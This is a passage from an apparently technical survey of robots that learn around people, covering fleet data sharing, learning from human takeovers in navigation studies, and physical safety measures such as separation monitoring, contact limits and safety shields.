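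The scoring rules cover mistakes such as dropped screws and knocked-over vases. In three of the five tasks, an attempt also fails if the robot makes no progress for more than eight seconds. A robot that correctly waited ten seconds for someone to move their hand would therefore fail. If operators used the same rule to label training data, the policy wouldn't learn to wait that long, because it copies only successful attempts.

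The system also loses some recordings that a safety investigator would want. If a robot's control process fails during an attempt, for instance because the robot loses power, the unfinished recording disappears. Training doesn't need it, because a partial attempt has no label, but some of those attempts may have ended because of a collision or because somebody switched the robot off in a hurry. A fleet that works near the public should save these recordings separately, even if it never trains on them.

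### Commercial fleets and the people they record

Commercial fleets were using remote help before these experiments. In 2022, Hoque and colleagues named Amazon, Nimble, Plus One, Waymo and Zoox as companies whose robots, from warehouse pickers to self-driving taxis, call remote operators when they are at risk or stuck. Using remote operators doesn't show that a company trains on their takeovers, because an operator may only get the robot moving again, without the recording ever changing the policy.

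The home robot makers 1X and Weave have said more about training, but 1X has only stated a plan. Weave has reported a drop in interventions, but that doesn't show whether the takeovers were the useful part of its data or whether the robot became safer around people.

The two large 2026 experiments are more detailed, but they aren't independent either. AgiBot employs many of the researchers on both teams, and both teams used its robots. The experiments show that pooled experience can improve a policy under the developer's own conditions, but they don't show how well such a fleet would work in homes or busy shops.

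Pooling also creates a privacy problem. The robots in both experiments upload complete attempts, including images from three cameras, and one phone-packaging attempt is about 1.58 gigabytes. Most of the people in images from a collection site are presumably staff, but images from a home could include guests and children who never agreed to be recorded.

Someone who objects to a recording later may not be able to undo its effect. The company can delete the video, but the policy has already learned from it and may be running on every robot in the fleet. It would be better to get permission before uploading anything, or to have the robot blur people first. However, blurring removes visual detail that the policy needs to learn how to behave around people.

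### How sharing spreads both corrections and mistakes

A fleet encounters rare failures sooner. If a dangerous failure happens once in 1,000 hours of operation, a single robot working eight hours a day would encounter it about once every four months. The 96-robot fleet, which logged about 660 robot-hours in its one-day run, would encounter it about every day and a half. If developers can fix the problem after seeing it once, no other robot has to repeat the mistake.

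But one example may not be enough. In Yu and colleagues' system, the sequence with a priority of 1.44 drops to about 0.11 after 20 more searches that don't select it, while every newly recorded sequence starts at 0.5. Common failures keep renewing the priority of relevant examples, but examples of a rare failure soon lose their influence. The search also needs a successful attempt to copy. If a robot hits someone's hand and no successful attempt includes a hand, the software will retrieve a similar scene without a hand, and the policy will learn nothing about avoiding people. To fix a rare but dangerous failure, somebody has to identify it and keep it in the training data, along with examples of what the robot should have done.

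A harmful update spreads just as easily to every robot that shares the policy. When Yu and colleagues trained on data from only eight robots, the policies for stool assembly and phone packaging became worse than the ones they started from. With 16 robots, phone packaging fell from 79.2% under the starting policy to 64.2% when the software copied successful attempts without using failures to select the relevant parts.

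Updating too often can also lower the success rate. With 16 robots, sending out a new version every 500 training steps gave 86.7% success, compared with 75.0% when updating every 100 steps. Updating every 1,500 steps gave 80.0%, though that difference could be chance. Yu and colleagues suggest that very frequent updates leave too little time to collect experience with each version.

In Learning While Deploying, the learner sends out a new version of the policy every 50 training steps, and in a test run half of these versions reached a robot within 38 seconds. Robots load a new version only between attempts, so the policy doesn't change while an arm is moving. In the 96-robot system, shared cloud computers calculate the actions, so a robot could apparently switch versions partway through an attempt, and a supervisor may have no way of noticing.

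Neither paper describes trying an update on a few robots before sending it to the rest, or automatically returning to an earlier version if something goes wrong. The 96-robot system has some of what this would require. It labels each set of actions with the policy version that produced it, so developers could trace a bad movement to a particular update. It also saves copies of the policy to recover from computer crashes, and developers could use these copies to undo a bad update.

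A staged release would catch frequent problems but would probably miss rare ones. Suppose developers run each new version on two robots for three hours before releasing it. If the update causes one dangerous movement per hour of operation, they will almost certainly see one. If it causes one every 100 hours of operation, they have only about a 6% chance of seeing it. Once the update is on the whole 96-robot fleet, with about 65 robots running at a time, even the rarer fault would cause a dangerous movement roughly every hour and a half.

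## Robots that learn while people walk past

Most of the robot arms described so far practised with only staff nearby, and some could have practised behind a fence. A delivery robot can't learn its whole job that way, because part of the job is getting past people. During training, a volunteer, a passing office worker or a simulated person has to walk in front of it.

### Learning from takeovers in a corridor

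Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, trained a four-wheeled delivery robot to drive along a corridor about 20 metres long and 2.5 metres wide. Obstacles lay on the floor, and people walked around the robot, sometimes directly across its path. The policy received only colour and depth images from the last second. Without earlier training or a reward, it learned entirely from a supervisor who took over with a joystick.

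PVP4Real builds on Proxy Value Propagation (PVP), which the same group published in 2023. Like HIL-SERL, PVP4Real trains a critic Q(s, a) that scores actions, but the scores come from takeovers.

Suppose the robot is heading for a person. The policy proposes to drive on and the supervisor brakes. The learner now has two actions for the same situation, and it trains the critic to give the human's action a value of +B and the overridden action a value of −B. Peng and colleagues set B to 1. The loss at each takeover step is

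(Q(s, a_H) − B)² + (Q(s, a_N) + B)²

where a_H is the human's action and a_N is the policy's. If the critic currently gives braking 0.4 and driving on 0.2, the loss is 0.36 + 1.44 = 1.8. Most of it comes from the action the supervisor rejected, which HG-DAgger would have ignored.

These labels exist only for the steps at which the supervisor had control. To spread them to other steps, PVP4Real uses temporal-difference learning, which adjusts the value of one step to fit the value of the next. It moves Q(s, a) towards

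γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next situation and the maximum is over the actions available there. This is similar to HIL-SERL's update without the reward. If γ were 0.9, an action leading to a situation where braking is worth 1 would get a value of 0.9, and the action before that would get 0.81.

Taken literally, the formula gives a good score to driving towards someone, as long as the robot can brake at the next step. In practice, the learner probably uses the current policy's choice instead of the true maximum, so approaching a person would score badly only until the policy had learned to brake. The robot could therefore learn to approach people and stop late, when it should keep its distance. *RLIF*, in contrast, penalises the actions that led to the takeover.

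The policy learns to choose actions with a high Q, and a cloning term, which the original PVP lacked, makes it more likely to repeat the human's actions. This is useful because a critic trained on a few minutes of data can easily overrate an action that nobody has tried.

### What 20 trials can show

The robot drove for about seven minutes, making 2,000 decisions at five per second, in a session that took about 15 minutes. Peng and colleagues then ran 20 trials of each of four sub-tasks and compared the results with those of a policy cloned from about the same amount of human driving.

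| Sub-task | Cloning | PVP4Real |
|---|---|---|
| Driving along an empty corridor | 25% | 100% |
| Passing a stationary obstacle | 50% | 85% |
| Passing a walking person | 45% | 90% |
| Stopping for a person who suddenly appears | 60% | 100% |

The differences in the last two rows are probably not due to chance. However, the real-robot tests didn't include another method that learns from takeovers, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the critic and how much from the corrections alone. Peng and colleagues made that comparison in a driving simulator, with software as the expert. There, PVP4Real completed the task more often than EIL and needed fewer interventions than the original PVP.

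The 90% success rate for passing a walking person comes from 18 successes in 20 trials, so the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 32%, at 95% confidence. A trial counts as a failure if the robot hits something or gets stuck where it should keep moving, so the two failures could mean that it hit a person twice or that it got stuck twice. Likewise, the cloned policy's 45% success rate doesn't mean that it hit someone in more than half of its trials. Peng and colleagues say it often got stuck, for instance facing a wall, though they also show it colliding with a person.

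In the emergency-stop test, a person outside the camera's view stepped in front of the robot and left after two seconds. The robot had to stop immediately and then start again. It did so in all 20 trials, but that result is still compatible with a 14% failure rate, which would mean seven failures a day if people stepped in front of the robot 50 times a day.

In a second task, the delivery robot and a four-legged robot learned to follow a person across an empty car park from about four metres behind. A trial failed if the robot lost the person, fell more than five metres behind or came within one metre. When the person stopped suddenly, the delivery robot succeeded in 85% of trials, compared with 45% for cloning. Most of its three failures were presumably from coming too close. The four-legged robot succeeded in all 100 trials, including sharp turns that were not in its training data.

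The supervisor was the main protection during training. The people also knew about the robot, and the university's ethics board had approved the experiments. Peng and colleagues don't give the robot's speed or mention a separate emergency stop. A robot half a metre wide in the middle of a 2.5-metre corridor has only a metre on each side, so a supervisor would have little time to correct a swerve.

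The group has since published two related methods, which Peng and colleagues summarise on their project page. Predictive Preference Learning gets more training examples from each takeover by assuming that the supervisor would also have taken over in the situations the robot was about to enter. The Adaptive Intervention Mechanism uses software to decide when to call the expert, as ThriftyDAgger does. Peng and colleagues report that it reduces the burden of takeovers by 40%.

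### A robot that approached office workers

To learn how people react to it, a robot needs far more than the few minutes of encounters that volunteers in a corridor can supply. In *SACSoN*, Hirose, Shah and colleagues (2023) collected the HuRoN dataset by sending small robots, built on Roomba vacuum-cleaner bases, through five office environments at a university. Over 24 days, the robots drove for 75 hours, covered 58.7 kilometres and had more than 4,000 encounters with people.

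A robot that avoids people records few close encounters, so Hirose and colleagues collected half of the dataset with a policy trained to approach people on the way to its goal. In a controlled comparison with five participants, this policy kept an average distance of 2.43 metres from people, versus 2.67 metres for the ordinary policy.

They used the recordings to train a network that predicts where a pedestrian will walk, given what the robot plans to do. The final navigation policy, SACSoN, then learned to disturb people as little as possible. For each plan, the software predicts the person's path twice, once with the robot carrying out the plan and once with the robot stopping to give way. The cost is the average squared distance between the two paths:

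(1/N) Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the person's predicted position at step i if the robot stops, qᵢ is the position if it carries on, and N is the number of steps. If the plan makes someone walk 0.3 metres to one side at each of eight steps, the cost is 0.09. A robot that forces people to move out of its way therefore incurs a cost even if it never touches them. A separate term penalises plans that bring the robot into someone's personal space, which Hirose and colleagues set at 0.45 metres.

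SACSoN compares three policies in 15 runs each, with pedestrians asked to walk around the robot. The SACSoN policy reached every goal and hit pedestrians once in its 15 runs. The same method trained on data from the ordinary policy hit them eight times, and an earlier navigation policy without the two extra terms hit them 20 times. This is fairly good evidence that recordings of close encounters help prevent later collisions, although 15 runs are few and the pedestrians knew they were in a test.

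Achieving this improvement put the office workers in the recordings at risk of being hit, and their main protection was the robot's small size. When its bumper touched something, the robot backed up half a metre and turned about 45 degrees. If it stayed stuck, a remote operator could drive it free. A bumper works only after contact, which may be acceptable for a robot on a vacuum-cleaner base but would not be for a heavy delivery vehicle. Hirose and colleagues don't report how often the robots hit people during the 75 hours, but other researchers could probably work this out by comparing the bumper signals in the dataset with the camera images.

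The university's human-subjects committee decided that the study did not meet the federal definition of research with human subjects. That decision determined which review rules applied, but we still don't know whether the workers would have agreed to take part. Hirose and colleagues call them bystanders and don't describe asking for their consent. A notice at the entrance might have made people behave a little less naturally, but that seems acceptable when the robot is trained to approach them.

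### Fine-tuning among pedestrians

SACSoN's final policy trained on recordings. Hirose, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *SELFI*, let a similar policy continue learning on a robot among pedestrians. The difficulty is that a new critic knows nothing at first and can quickly ruin a policy that already works. SELFI therefore adds the learned value to the score on which the policy originally trained:

Q(s, τ) = J(s, τ) + Q̄(s, a)

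Here τ is the policy's plan for the next eight actions, a is the first of them, J is the original score, and Q̄ is a learned correction. Q̄ starts near zero, so at first the robot behaves much as it did before. It can already avoid pedestrians most of the time, though this doesn't make exploration safe.

The robot chooses an action three times a second, with some random noise added so that it explores. It receives a new version of the policy about once a minute, for up to two hours. Its reward increases with speed towards the goal, with three penalties:

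- 0.3 when the bumper detects a collision
- 0.3 when the floor is uneven, unless there is also a collision
- 0.1 when a person is within half a metre of the robot's edge, allowing for a small margin

The collision penalty is the same for a person as for a small box, apart from the extra 0.1 for being close to someone. Crowding a person for one second adds a penalty of 3 × 0.1 = 0.3, as much as a collision. That may be reasonable for a light robot that nudges people gently, but developers of a heavier one would need to set a far larger penalty for hitting a person. Collisions also have to happen before the policy can learn from this penalty.

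After training, Hirose and colleagues ran each policy for five laps in each of three environments, with arranged encounters because ordinary foot traffic is too unpredictable for a fair comparison. The published figures appear to be averages per lap. If so, the totals over 15 laps were as follows:

| Method | Collisions with pedestrians | Operator interventions |
|---|---|---|
| SELFI | 3 | 4 |
| SACSoN, fine-tuned on its original score | 12 | 11 |
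| Conventional planner | 20 | 11 |
| Residual reinforcement learning | 48 | 31 |

Residual reinforcement learning, which adjusts an existing controller's actions much as BEE does, had 16 times as many collisions as SELFI, so the choice of learning method can greatly affect people nearby. Robots using SELFI spent about 8 seconds per lap too close to someone, compared with 18 seconds for those using fine-tuned SACSoN. Twelve volunteers from the campus rated their encounters with the robots, and SELFI's advantage was statistically significant on four of nine questions.

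During training, the number of operator interventions per lap fell almost to zero by the fifteenth. As with BC-Z, this count is a weak measure of safety, because the robot could bump into someone and continue without help. The trained policy still hit a pedestrian about once every five laps.

Two of SELFI's researchers have since worked on a larger system, LiReN, described in *Lifelong Autonomous Improvement of Navigation Foundation Models in the Wild* (Stachowicz, Ignatova and Levine, 2025). The team first trains a general navigation model on recorded data, then lets it improve while it carries out tasks where it is deployed. The team believes LiReN is the first navigation foundation model that can do this in open-world settings. The longer a robot learns in such places, the more likely it is to meet people who don't know it is still learning.

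### Learning the settings of a conventional planner

Takeovers can also improve a robot without a neural network steering it. In APPLI, one of the methods Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2021) describe in *APPL*, a conventional planner chooses every movement. It simulates possible motions a short time ahead and picks the one with the best combination of progress and distance from obstacles. When the robot gets into trouble, a person takes over, and the software looks for planner settings that would have produced nearly the same movement as the person's. It stores these settings and learns to recognise when to use them again.

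The settings include the maximum speed and the margin the planner adds around obstacles. Xiao and colleagues argue that the robot keeps the planner's safety and remains easy to explain, while adapting to new places. This is a good argument for keeping the planner, but the planner's safety also depends on its settings. Suppose the planner normally keeps 30 centimetres from obstacles, and a person steers the robot through a doorway with 10 centimetres to spare. The software may then reduce the margin to 10 centimetres. If it later mistakes a gap between two people for a doorway, the robot will pass 10 centimetres from them. Developers could prevent this by fixing a minimum margin and a maximum speed that learning can't change.

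A person accompanied the small ground robot in Xiao and colleagues' experiments, which concerned cramped spaces rather than crowds.

### Participants and bystanders as training company

People who know they are in an experiment can hide a policy's mistakes by getting out of the robot's way. Suppose a robot drives towards a participant, who has been watching it and steps aside at the last moment. There is no collision, so the supervisor may see no need to take over. PVP4Real then treats this like any other part of the drive without an intervention, and the policy may learn to keep going when someone is in front of it. Someone reading a phone would not have stepped aside. SACSoN's cost could penalize this mistake if its network predicts the sidestep, because the person would have walked straight on if the robot had stopped.

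Bystanders also do things that participants rarely do. A child may run up to the robot or crouch beside it, below the camera's view. Someone who is blind or carrying a large box may not notice it. Other people will test it by blocking its way or jumping in front of it. A policy trained on encounters in which one person appears and leaves after two seconds may not respond appropriately to three children who stay.

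The data in these studies cover a narrow range of people and settings. Hirose and colleagues say that HuRoN lacks complex scenes with groups of pedestrians and covers only office buildings. Children are presumably rare there. Of the 17 people who rated SACSoN, 80% were students.

The best reason to train with participants is that they can refuse. They can also learn where the stop button is, leave when they want, and report a near miss the sensors missed. Elaine Herzberg, whom the test car killed in Tempe, had none of these options. The strongest argument for including bystanders is that the finished robot will work among them, and volunteers can't convincingly imitate people who haven't noticed it.

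A developer can reduce the risk by recording bystanders and exploring new movements at separate times. HuRoN's collection policy changed only at the end of each day, whereas SELFI's changed about once a minute and added random noise to its actions. A fixed policy that has already passed tests with participants could record how bystanders react without trying untested movements on them. The robot should also keep its distance from bystanders, which HuRoN's collection policy was trained not to do.

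### Why many groups use simulated people

Many researchers avoid the problem by training in simulation. Kapoor, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *SocNavGym*, argue that reinforcement learning offers no safety guarantees and needs so much data that learning in the real world is unfeasible. PVP4Real learned in minutes with a supervisor, and SELFI learned in two hours from an existing policy, which suggests that the claim about feasibility is too strong. But neither could safely let a policy collide with people thousands of times while it learns to avoid them, as a simulator can.

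In *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception*, Van Der Meer, Garulli and colleagues (2026) train a system called JESSI in simulation, with a penalty of 0.5 for hitting a person and 0.05 for hitting an object. The simulated people can't see the robot during training, so they never make way for it and the policy can't learn to clear a path by driving at them. JESSI also uses the latest laser scan to limit the robot's speed and turning so that its next movement doesn't hit a stationary obstacle. Van Der Meer and colleagues then tested the policy on two real robots.

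However, a person who can't see the robot also can't stop to look at it, follow it or get in its way on purpose. Hirose and colleagues' *SACSoN* experiments suggest how much simulation misses. A network trained only on simulated pedestrians had an average squared error of 0.0147 when predicting where people would walk. Training instead on the recordings in which the robot approached people reduced the error by 43%, to 0.0084. Adding the simulated data to those recordings reduced it only to 0.0083. The real recordings may have had an advantage if the test data came from the same buildings, but this is still the best evidence here for recording real people.

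*Socially Aware Navigation for Mobile Robots* (Kabir and Mysorewala, 2025) compares more than 100 studies of reinforcement learning for navigation around people. It finds that policies are hard to move from simulation to real robots and that the field has no standard measures of social behaviour. The lack of standard measures also makes safety claims hard to compare. *SELFI* counts collisions with pedestrians separately, but the PVP4Real results combine them with collisions with objects and cases where the robot got stuck, so the published figures don't show which robot was less likely to hit someone.

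## Physical limits and safety shields during exploration

A policy that is still exploring will sometimes choose a dangerous movement, and neither a supervisor nor a learned alarm will catch every one in time. A robot that trains near people therefore needs protection that works even when the policy is wrong. This protection ranges from a simple fence to a safety shield, the most elaborate kind, which is a separate program that checks each proposed action and replaces it if it could break a stated safety condition.

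### Fences, light curtains and slow arms

A fence with a gate that cuts the motors when opened protects everyone outside it, however badly the policy behaves. Factories often use a light curtain instead, a set of beams that stops the robot when someone crosses them. Either suits a robot that practises unattended, but both are much less practical when someone has to reset the scene after every attempt. A delivery robot in a corridor can't use them at all.

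Keeping people away also reduces how much a robot gets done when it shares a table with a person. For *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024) recorded six people doing tasks such as stacking blocks and driving screws next to a stopped robot arm. They then simulated how much of a pick-and-place routine the arm would have completed under different safety rules. Under a rule that stopped the arm whenever any part of the person came within 1.17 metres of its base, the arm completed only 6.8% of the movement it would have made without any rule.

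Another simple measure is to make the arm light and slow. A moving object's kinetic energy is ½mv², so halving the speed cuts the energy to a quarter. An arm that hits like a 4-kilogram mass carries 2 joules at 1 m/s but 0.125 joules at 0.25 m/s. The final draft of ISO 10218-2, the international standard for industrial robot applications, included a mode in which any contact below 0.25 m/s counts as safe. Thumm and colleagues disagree, because a heavy robot can exceed the force limits even at that speed and a sharp tool can injure someone. In their simulation, the speed limit also reduced the arm's progress to 38.5% of normal.

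### Compliant control and the first blow

Compliant control makes an arm yield when something pushes against it. HIL-SERL's spring-like controller, for example, could cap its force at 10 newtons. This works well against sustained pressure, because an arm resting against someone's hand would push with no more than 10 newtons and the person could push it away.

The cap doesn't limit the first blow. A moving arm carries kinetic energy whatever its spring is doing, and whatever it hits has to absorb that energy. For a trapped body part, Thumm and colleagues convert energy into peak force with a formula from the ISO draft:

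F = √(2KT)

where T is the energy and K is the stiffness of the body part. Suppose an arm that hits like a 4-kilogram mass strikes a trapped hand at 0.5 m/s, and the hand's stiffness is 75,000 newtons per metre. The energy is 0.5 joules and the peak force is about 274 newtons, or 27 times the spring's cap. A free hand would give way, so the force on it would be lower. To protect people, the robot has to be slow before contact as well as gentle afterwards.

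Thumm and colleagues report that systems that stop the arm when they sense contact through its motors react too slowly to reduce the first peak in contact force by much. Their contact sensor took up to 100 milliseconds to respond, during which an arm moving at 0.5 m/s travels 5 centimetres. Detection still helps against clamping because it limits how long the arm keeps pressing.

Zhang and colleagues describe limits on peak force, on how quickly force rises, and on impulse, which is force accumulated over time. They also describe energy tanks, which are software budgets for the energy the controller may put into the arm. Thumm and colleagues object that existing energy-tank methods ignore where the person is, so the energy limit has to stay low all the time.

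These limits have to operate below the policy, where training can't change them. According to Zhang and colleagues, most learning methods for contact tasks output target positions, forces or stiffnesses rather than raw motor torques, which allows a protective controller to run between the policy and the motors. A policy that commands forces directly, as in the Jenga and pan-flipping tasks, needs a separate limit.

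### The protective separation distance

If the robot must not touch anyone while it is moving, it has to start braking while they are still far enough away. Engineers call this speed and separation monitoring. The protective separation distance is the sum of everything that can close the gap before the robot stops:

S = v_h(t_r + t_b) + v_r t_r + d_b + C + Z

Here v_h and v_r are the speeds of the person and the robot, t_r is the system's reaction time, t_b is the braking time, and d_b is the distance the robot travels while braking. C is the intrusion allowance, the distance someone's hand can get past a sensor before the sensor detects it. Z is the combined error in measuring the positions of the person and the robot.

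Suppose a person walks at 1.6 m/s towards a robot that is moving towards them at 1 m/s. The system reacts in 0.1 seconds, and the robot brakes uniformly for 0.3 seconds.

- The person covers 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 metres.
- The robot covers 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 metres before it starts braking.
- It covers another ½ × 1 × 0.3 = 0.15 metres while braking.

The total is 0.89 metres before the last two terms. If the intrusion allowance is 10 centimetres and the measurement errors add up to 6 centimetres, the robot has to start reacting at 1.05 metres.

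This distance is much shorter than the roughly 3.6 metres needed with a supervisor and a stop button. Most of the 0.89 metres comes from the person walking, so faster sensing and harder braking help more than they seem to. Slowing the robot to 0.25 m/s also helps. With the same deceleration, it stops in 0.075 seconds and the first three terms add up to only 0.31 metres.

The calculation depends on the assumed walking speed. Someone running at 3 m/s covers 1.2 metres in the same 0.4 seconds, so a robot that waits until they are 0.89 metres away to stop will still be moving when they reach it. The formula also does not protect a person the sensor fails to detect, such as a child crouching behind a box.

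### Limits on permitted contact

A robot can't stay a metre away from someone while taking an object from their hand. For such tasks, the standards allow power and force limiting, which lets the robot touch a person as long as the contact stays below set limits. The ISO draft gives limits for force, pressure and energy. Pressure matters because the same force does more damage over a smaller area. Fifty newtons spread over 5 square centimetres produces a pressure of 10 newtons per square centimetre, but the same force on a 0.05-square-centimetre edge produces 1,000.

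The limits also depend on how long contact lasts. During the first half second, they restrict the peak of the impact. After that, they restrict steady pressing, which must stay below the level at which pain starts.

The risk of injury also depends on whether the body part can move when it is hit. A hand trapped between the robot arm and a table absorbs the whole impact, while a free hand is pushed along with the arm. Thumm and colleagues cite experiments in which serious skin injuries occurred at impact speeds 5 to 20 times higher when the body part was free than when it was trapped.

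The table shows some of their energy limits. The speeds in the last column are for an arm that hits like a mass of 4.26 kilograms, as their robot did in one test.

| Contact | Energy limit | Speed at that energy |
|---|---|---|
| Hand, blunt robot part | 0.49 J | 0.48 m/s |
| Hand free to move, edged tool | 0.375 J | 0.42 m/s |
| Face, blunt robot part | 0.11 J | 0.23 m/s |
| Clamped hand, edged tool | 0.02 J | 0.10 m/s |

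At 0.25 m/s, this arm would carry about 0.13 joules of kinetic energy. That is slightly more than is safe for a face, and more than six times what is safe for a hand clamped between an edged tool and a table. A fixed speed limit therefore isn't enough when the robot holds tools.

These limits are uncertain. Estimates of when people start to feel pain vary widely between studies. No ISO standard gave force limits for sharp contacts when Thumm and colleagues wrote, so they relied on tests with substitute tissue, which they assumed resembles human skin. The pain studies presumably involved adults, so the limits could be too high for children.

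### A fast checker for a slow learner

*Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm and Althoff, 2022) combined separation monitoring with reinforcement learning. The policy can propose any action, but the robot carries it out only if the safety shield allows it.

1. Five times a second, the policy proposes a goal, meaning a new angle for each of the robot's six joints. Each goal angle is at most 0.4 radians, or about 23 degrees, from the current one.
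2. The shield plans a smooth movement towards that goal.
3. Every 4 milliseconds, it considers the next small step of this movement, followed by a full stop along the same path.
4. It calculates all the space the arm would sweep through before it came to rest, and all the space the person could reach in that time.
5. If the two spaces don't overlap, the robot may take the step, and the stopping movement becomes its new backup. If they do overlap, the robot carries out the last backup that passed the check.

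The robot starts at rest, which is safe. It takes a step only if a verified stop is available at the end of that step, so it always has a safe way to stop, however long it runs.

The check has to be fast, so the shield represents arms, legs and robot links as capsules, which are cylinders with rounded ends. Each capsule grows with the time the person has to move. At the shield's braking limit, a joint turning at 2 radians per second needs at least 0.2 seconds to stop. In that time, a hand moving at 2 m/s could travel 40 centimetres in any direction, so the shield treats all the space within that distance as occupied.

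The guarantee depends on three assumptions:

- No joint of the person's body moves faster than 2 m/s.
- The system measures the person's position within a known error, for example by motion capture.
- The robot follows its planned movement exactly.

None of these assumptions concerns the policy, so the shield can protect people even from a policy in its first minute of training. But each assumption can fail. People sometimes move faster than 2 m/s, and a heavy load could lengthen the braking distance. Thumm and Althoff point to an existing method that allows for tracking errors. Their group's later papers assume that people move at up to 1.6 m/s, citing the same standard. In the worked example above, assuming 2 m/s would add 16 centimetres.

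The shield guarantees only that the robot stops before anyone touches it. A person can still walk into the stationary arm, which Thumm and Althoff count as a safe collision.

### What the shield did to learning

In a simulated test of the shield, a robot arm on a work table had to reach a target while a simulated person walked up and used a wrench. The person's movements came from only one real motion-capture recording, shifted by up to 20 centimetres and started up to a second late. Training ran for 6,000 attempts.

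In the first experiment the targets were random. Without the shield, the arm had a dangerous collision in about 20% of attempts, or about 1,200 over the whole training run if that rate held. With the shield it had none. Both policies eventually reached about 65% of the targets, though the unshielded one learned slightly faster. The person walked into the stationary arm in about 10% of the shielded policy's attempts, and time ran out in about 25%, mostly because the person was in the way.

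In the second experiment, the person stood on the direct path to the target. The unshielded arm hit them in almost every attempt during the first half of training and in about a quarter of attempts later, and it never learned to reach the target. The shielded arm learned to go around them. Every collision ended the attempt, so the unshielded policy had much less chance to find a way past. Penalising collisions heavily didn't help.

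This is good evidence that a shield doesn't have to interfere with learning, and may even help. The zero collisions are weaker evidence than they seem, because the simulated person never broke the shield's assumptions. They show that the shield works as intended, but not that real people always move slowly enough or stay in view of the sensors. The simulated person's motion was also a recording, so it couldn't change in response to the arm.

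A policy trained with a shield may not be safe without it. When the shield stops the arm, the training data still record the action that the policy proposed. The reward is −1 for every step until the arm reaches the target, so a blocked movement is penalized only through the time it loses. The policy learned to go around the person because waiting was slower. It may keep proposing dangerous actions where being blocked causes little delay, so the shield has to stay on after training.

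Unlike a learned safety critic, the shield needs no examples of people getting hurt. Its backup is also a verified stop, unlike the early aborts in reset-free learning.

### Tests on real robots

A shield that stops the robot before every contact rules out handovers. *Human-Robot Gym* (2023), a simulation benchmark for reinforcement learning next to people, therefore added a mode in which the shield slows the arm to 5 millimetres per second before any contact. Contact at that speed is very gentle, but the arm would take 20 seconds to cover the last 10 centimetres.

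Thumm and colleagues relaxed the rule in a system called SARA shield. For every possible contact, the system checks whether the robot could clamp the person. It rules out clamping if, for instance, the gap between the robot and the table is wider than the body part, or the robot is moving away from the table. It then slows the arm until the arm's energy is below the limit for that type of contact. The results table compares SARA shield with simpler rules in the simulation based on the six people's recorded movements.

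| Rule | Share of normal movement, blunt tool | Provably safe under its assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 m of the base | 6.8% | Yes |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% | No |
| Stop at the last safe moment, as in the 2022 shield | 59.2% | Yes |
| SARA shield, treating every contact as clamping | 82.3% | Yes |
| SARA shield | 92.6% | Yes |

The results on hardware were similar. While a user worked at the same table as a real Schunk arm, the arm completed 93.7% of its normal movement with SARA shield, compared with 55.9% when it had to stop before every contact. A safer rule therefore doesn't have to slow the robot down, provided the system knows where the person is and what they might hit.

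Thumm and colleagues also fitted the arm with four shapes of tool and drove it into a certified force sensor that imitated five body parts. They repeated each combination five times, and none of the 100 impacts exceeded its limit. They entered the person's position by hand, so the result supports the energy and force calculations but doesn't test how well the system detects people. The method also assumes that nobody actively moves into a painful contact. If someone turns quickly and hits the arm with their elbow, the guarantee doesn't cover the energy they add.

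Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, applied the approach to learned policies on a real Franka arm. These policies produce a sequence of actions at once, so the software first joins the actions into one smooth movement and then checks it up to 1,000 times a second. The arm sorted blocks while a person took others from the same table. It also took blocks from a moving hand and delivered food on a fork. In the measured feeding trials, it put the fork into a hole in a printed face, and a real person took part only in a demonstration.

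Without the shield, the policies violated the safety condition 56% of the time, and at least once in every rollout. A violation means that an unsafe contact was possible if the person moved in the worst way, not that the robot hit someone. With the shield, there were no violations in 120 rollouts, but the true share of rollouts with a violation could still be as high as 2.5%, at 95% confidence. The success rate was 80% with the shield and 79% without it.

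Römer and colleagues' most useful result for robot learning is that a shield interfered less with the task when it braked the robot along its planned path than when it changed the path. In the sorting task, the robot succeeded 80% of the time with braking and 43% with a control barrier function, a popular alternative that changes a proposed action just enough to keep the robot out of an unsafe region. This often means steering the arm away from the person, and the arm ended up in positions that no demonstration had covered. The researchers also gave their policies no information about the arm's speed, so that slowing down wouldn't produce unfamiliar inputs.

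The group has tested the shield in simulation with policies that are still learning, and on real arms with scripted movements and finished policies. None of these papers tests a policy that explores on a real arm next to a real person. The shield's logic doesn't rule this out, but the sensors would have to work for people who wear no motion-capture markers and haven't agreed to take part.

### X-Safe and scenes that hold still

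*X-Safe* (Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues, June 2026) gives a different kind of guarantee. Its shield is meant to work on any robot arm without much engineering. It needs only a description of the arm, the positions of nearby objects, and a simulator that can check whether a given pose would cause a collision.

Before each action, X-Safe tests many nearby poses in the simulator. When a pose collides, it cuts off that part of the space with a flat boundary, and it repeats this until few of the sampled poses collide. The remaining region contains mostly safe poses. If the policy's action might take the arm out of this region, X-Safe shortens the movement but keeps its direction. If it can't find a good enough region in time, it moves the arm towards the middle of the best region it has found, away from the obstacles.

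The guarantee has the form

P(more than a fraction ε of the region collides) ≤ δ

with ε set to 0.02 and δ to 0.005. So with a probability of at least 99.5%, no more than 2% of the region leads to a collision. For a sequence of n actions the bound grows to nδ. With eight actions, the chance that at least one region is worse than promised could be as high as 4%.

This statement is about the region, and Beaudin and colleagues extend it to the action by assuming that the policy picks actions evenly from the region. A policy that keeps reaching towards an object may choose from the bad 2% more often. They argue that the assumption is reasonable because the robot takes only one action from each region, and they sample extra poses around the intended movement. The number of samples may also be too low. If the formula uses natural logarithms, these settings require about 2,100 samples per test,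 but the published settings list 1,024.

The measured results are better than the bound. In a simulated task, an arm had to pick a can out of a cluttered bin. With the policy alone, the arm succeeded in 73.3% of attempts and was in collision for 31.3% of time steps. With X-Safe, it succeeded in 66.4% of attempts, and collisions fell to 0.04% of time steps according to the paper's table, or 0.02% according to its text. RAIL, an earlier shield, allowed collisions in 0.8% of time steps and cut success to 53.2%.

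A real arm with an obstacle in its usual path touched something in all 25 runs without X-Safe and in none of the 25 runs with it. With X-Safe, the success rate fell from 52% to 44%, a difference of two runs, and successful runs took almost twice as long.

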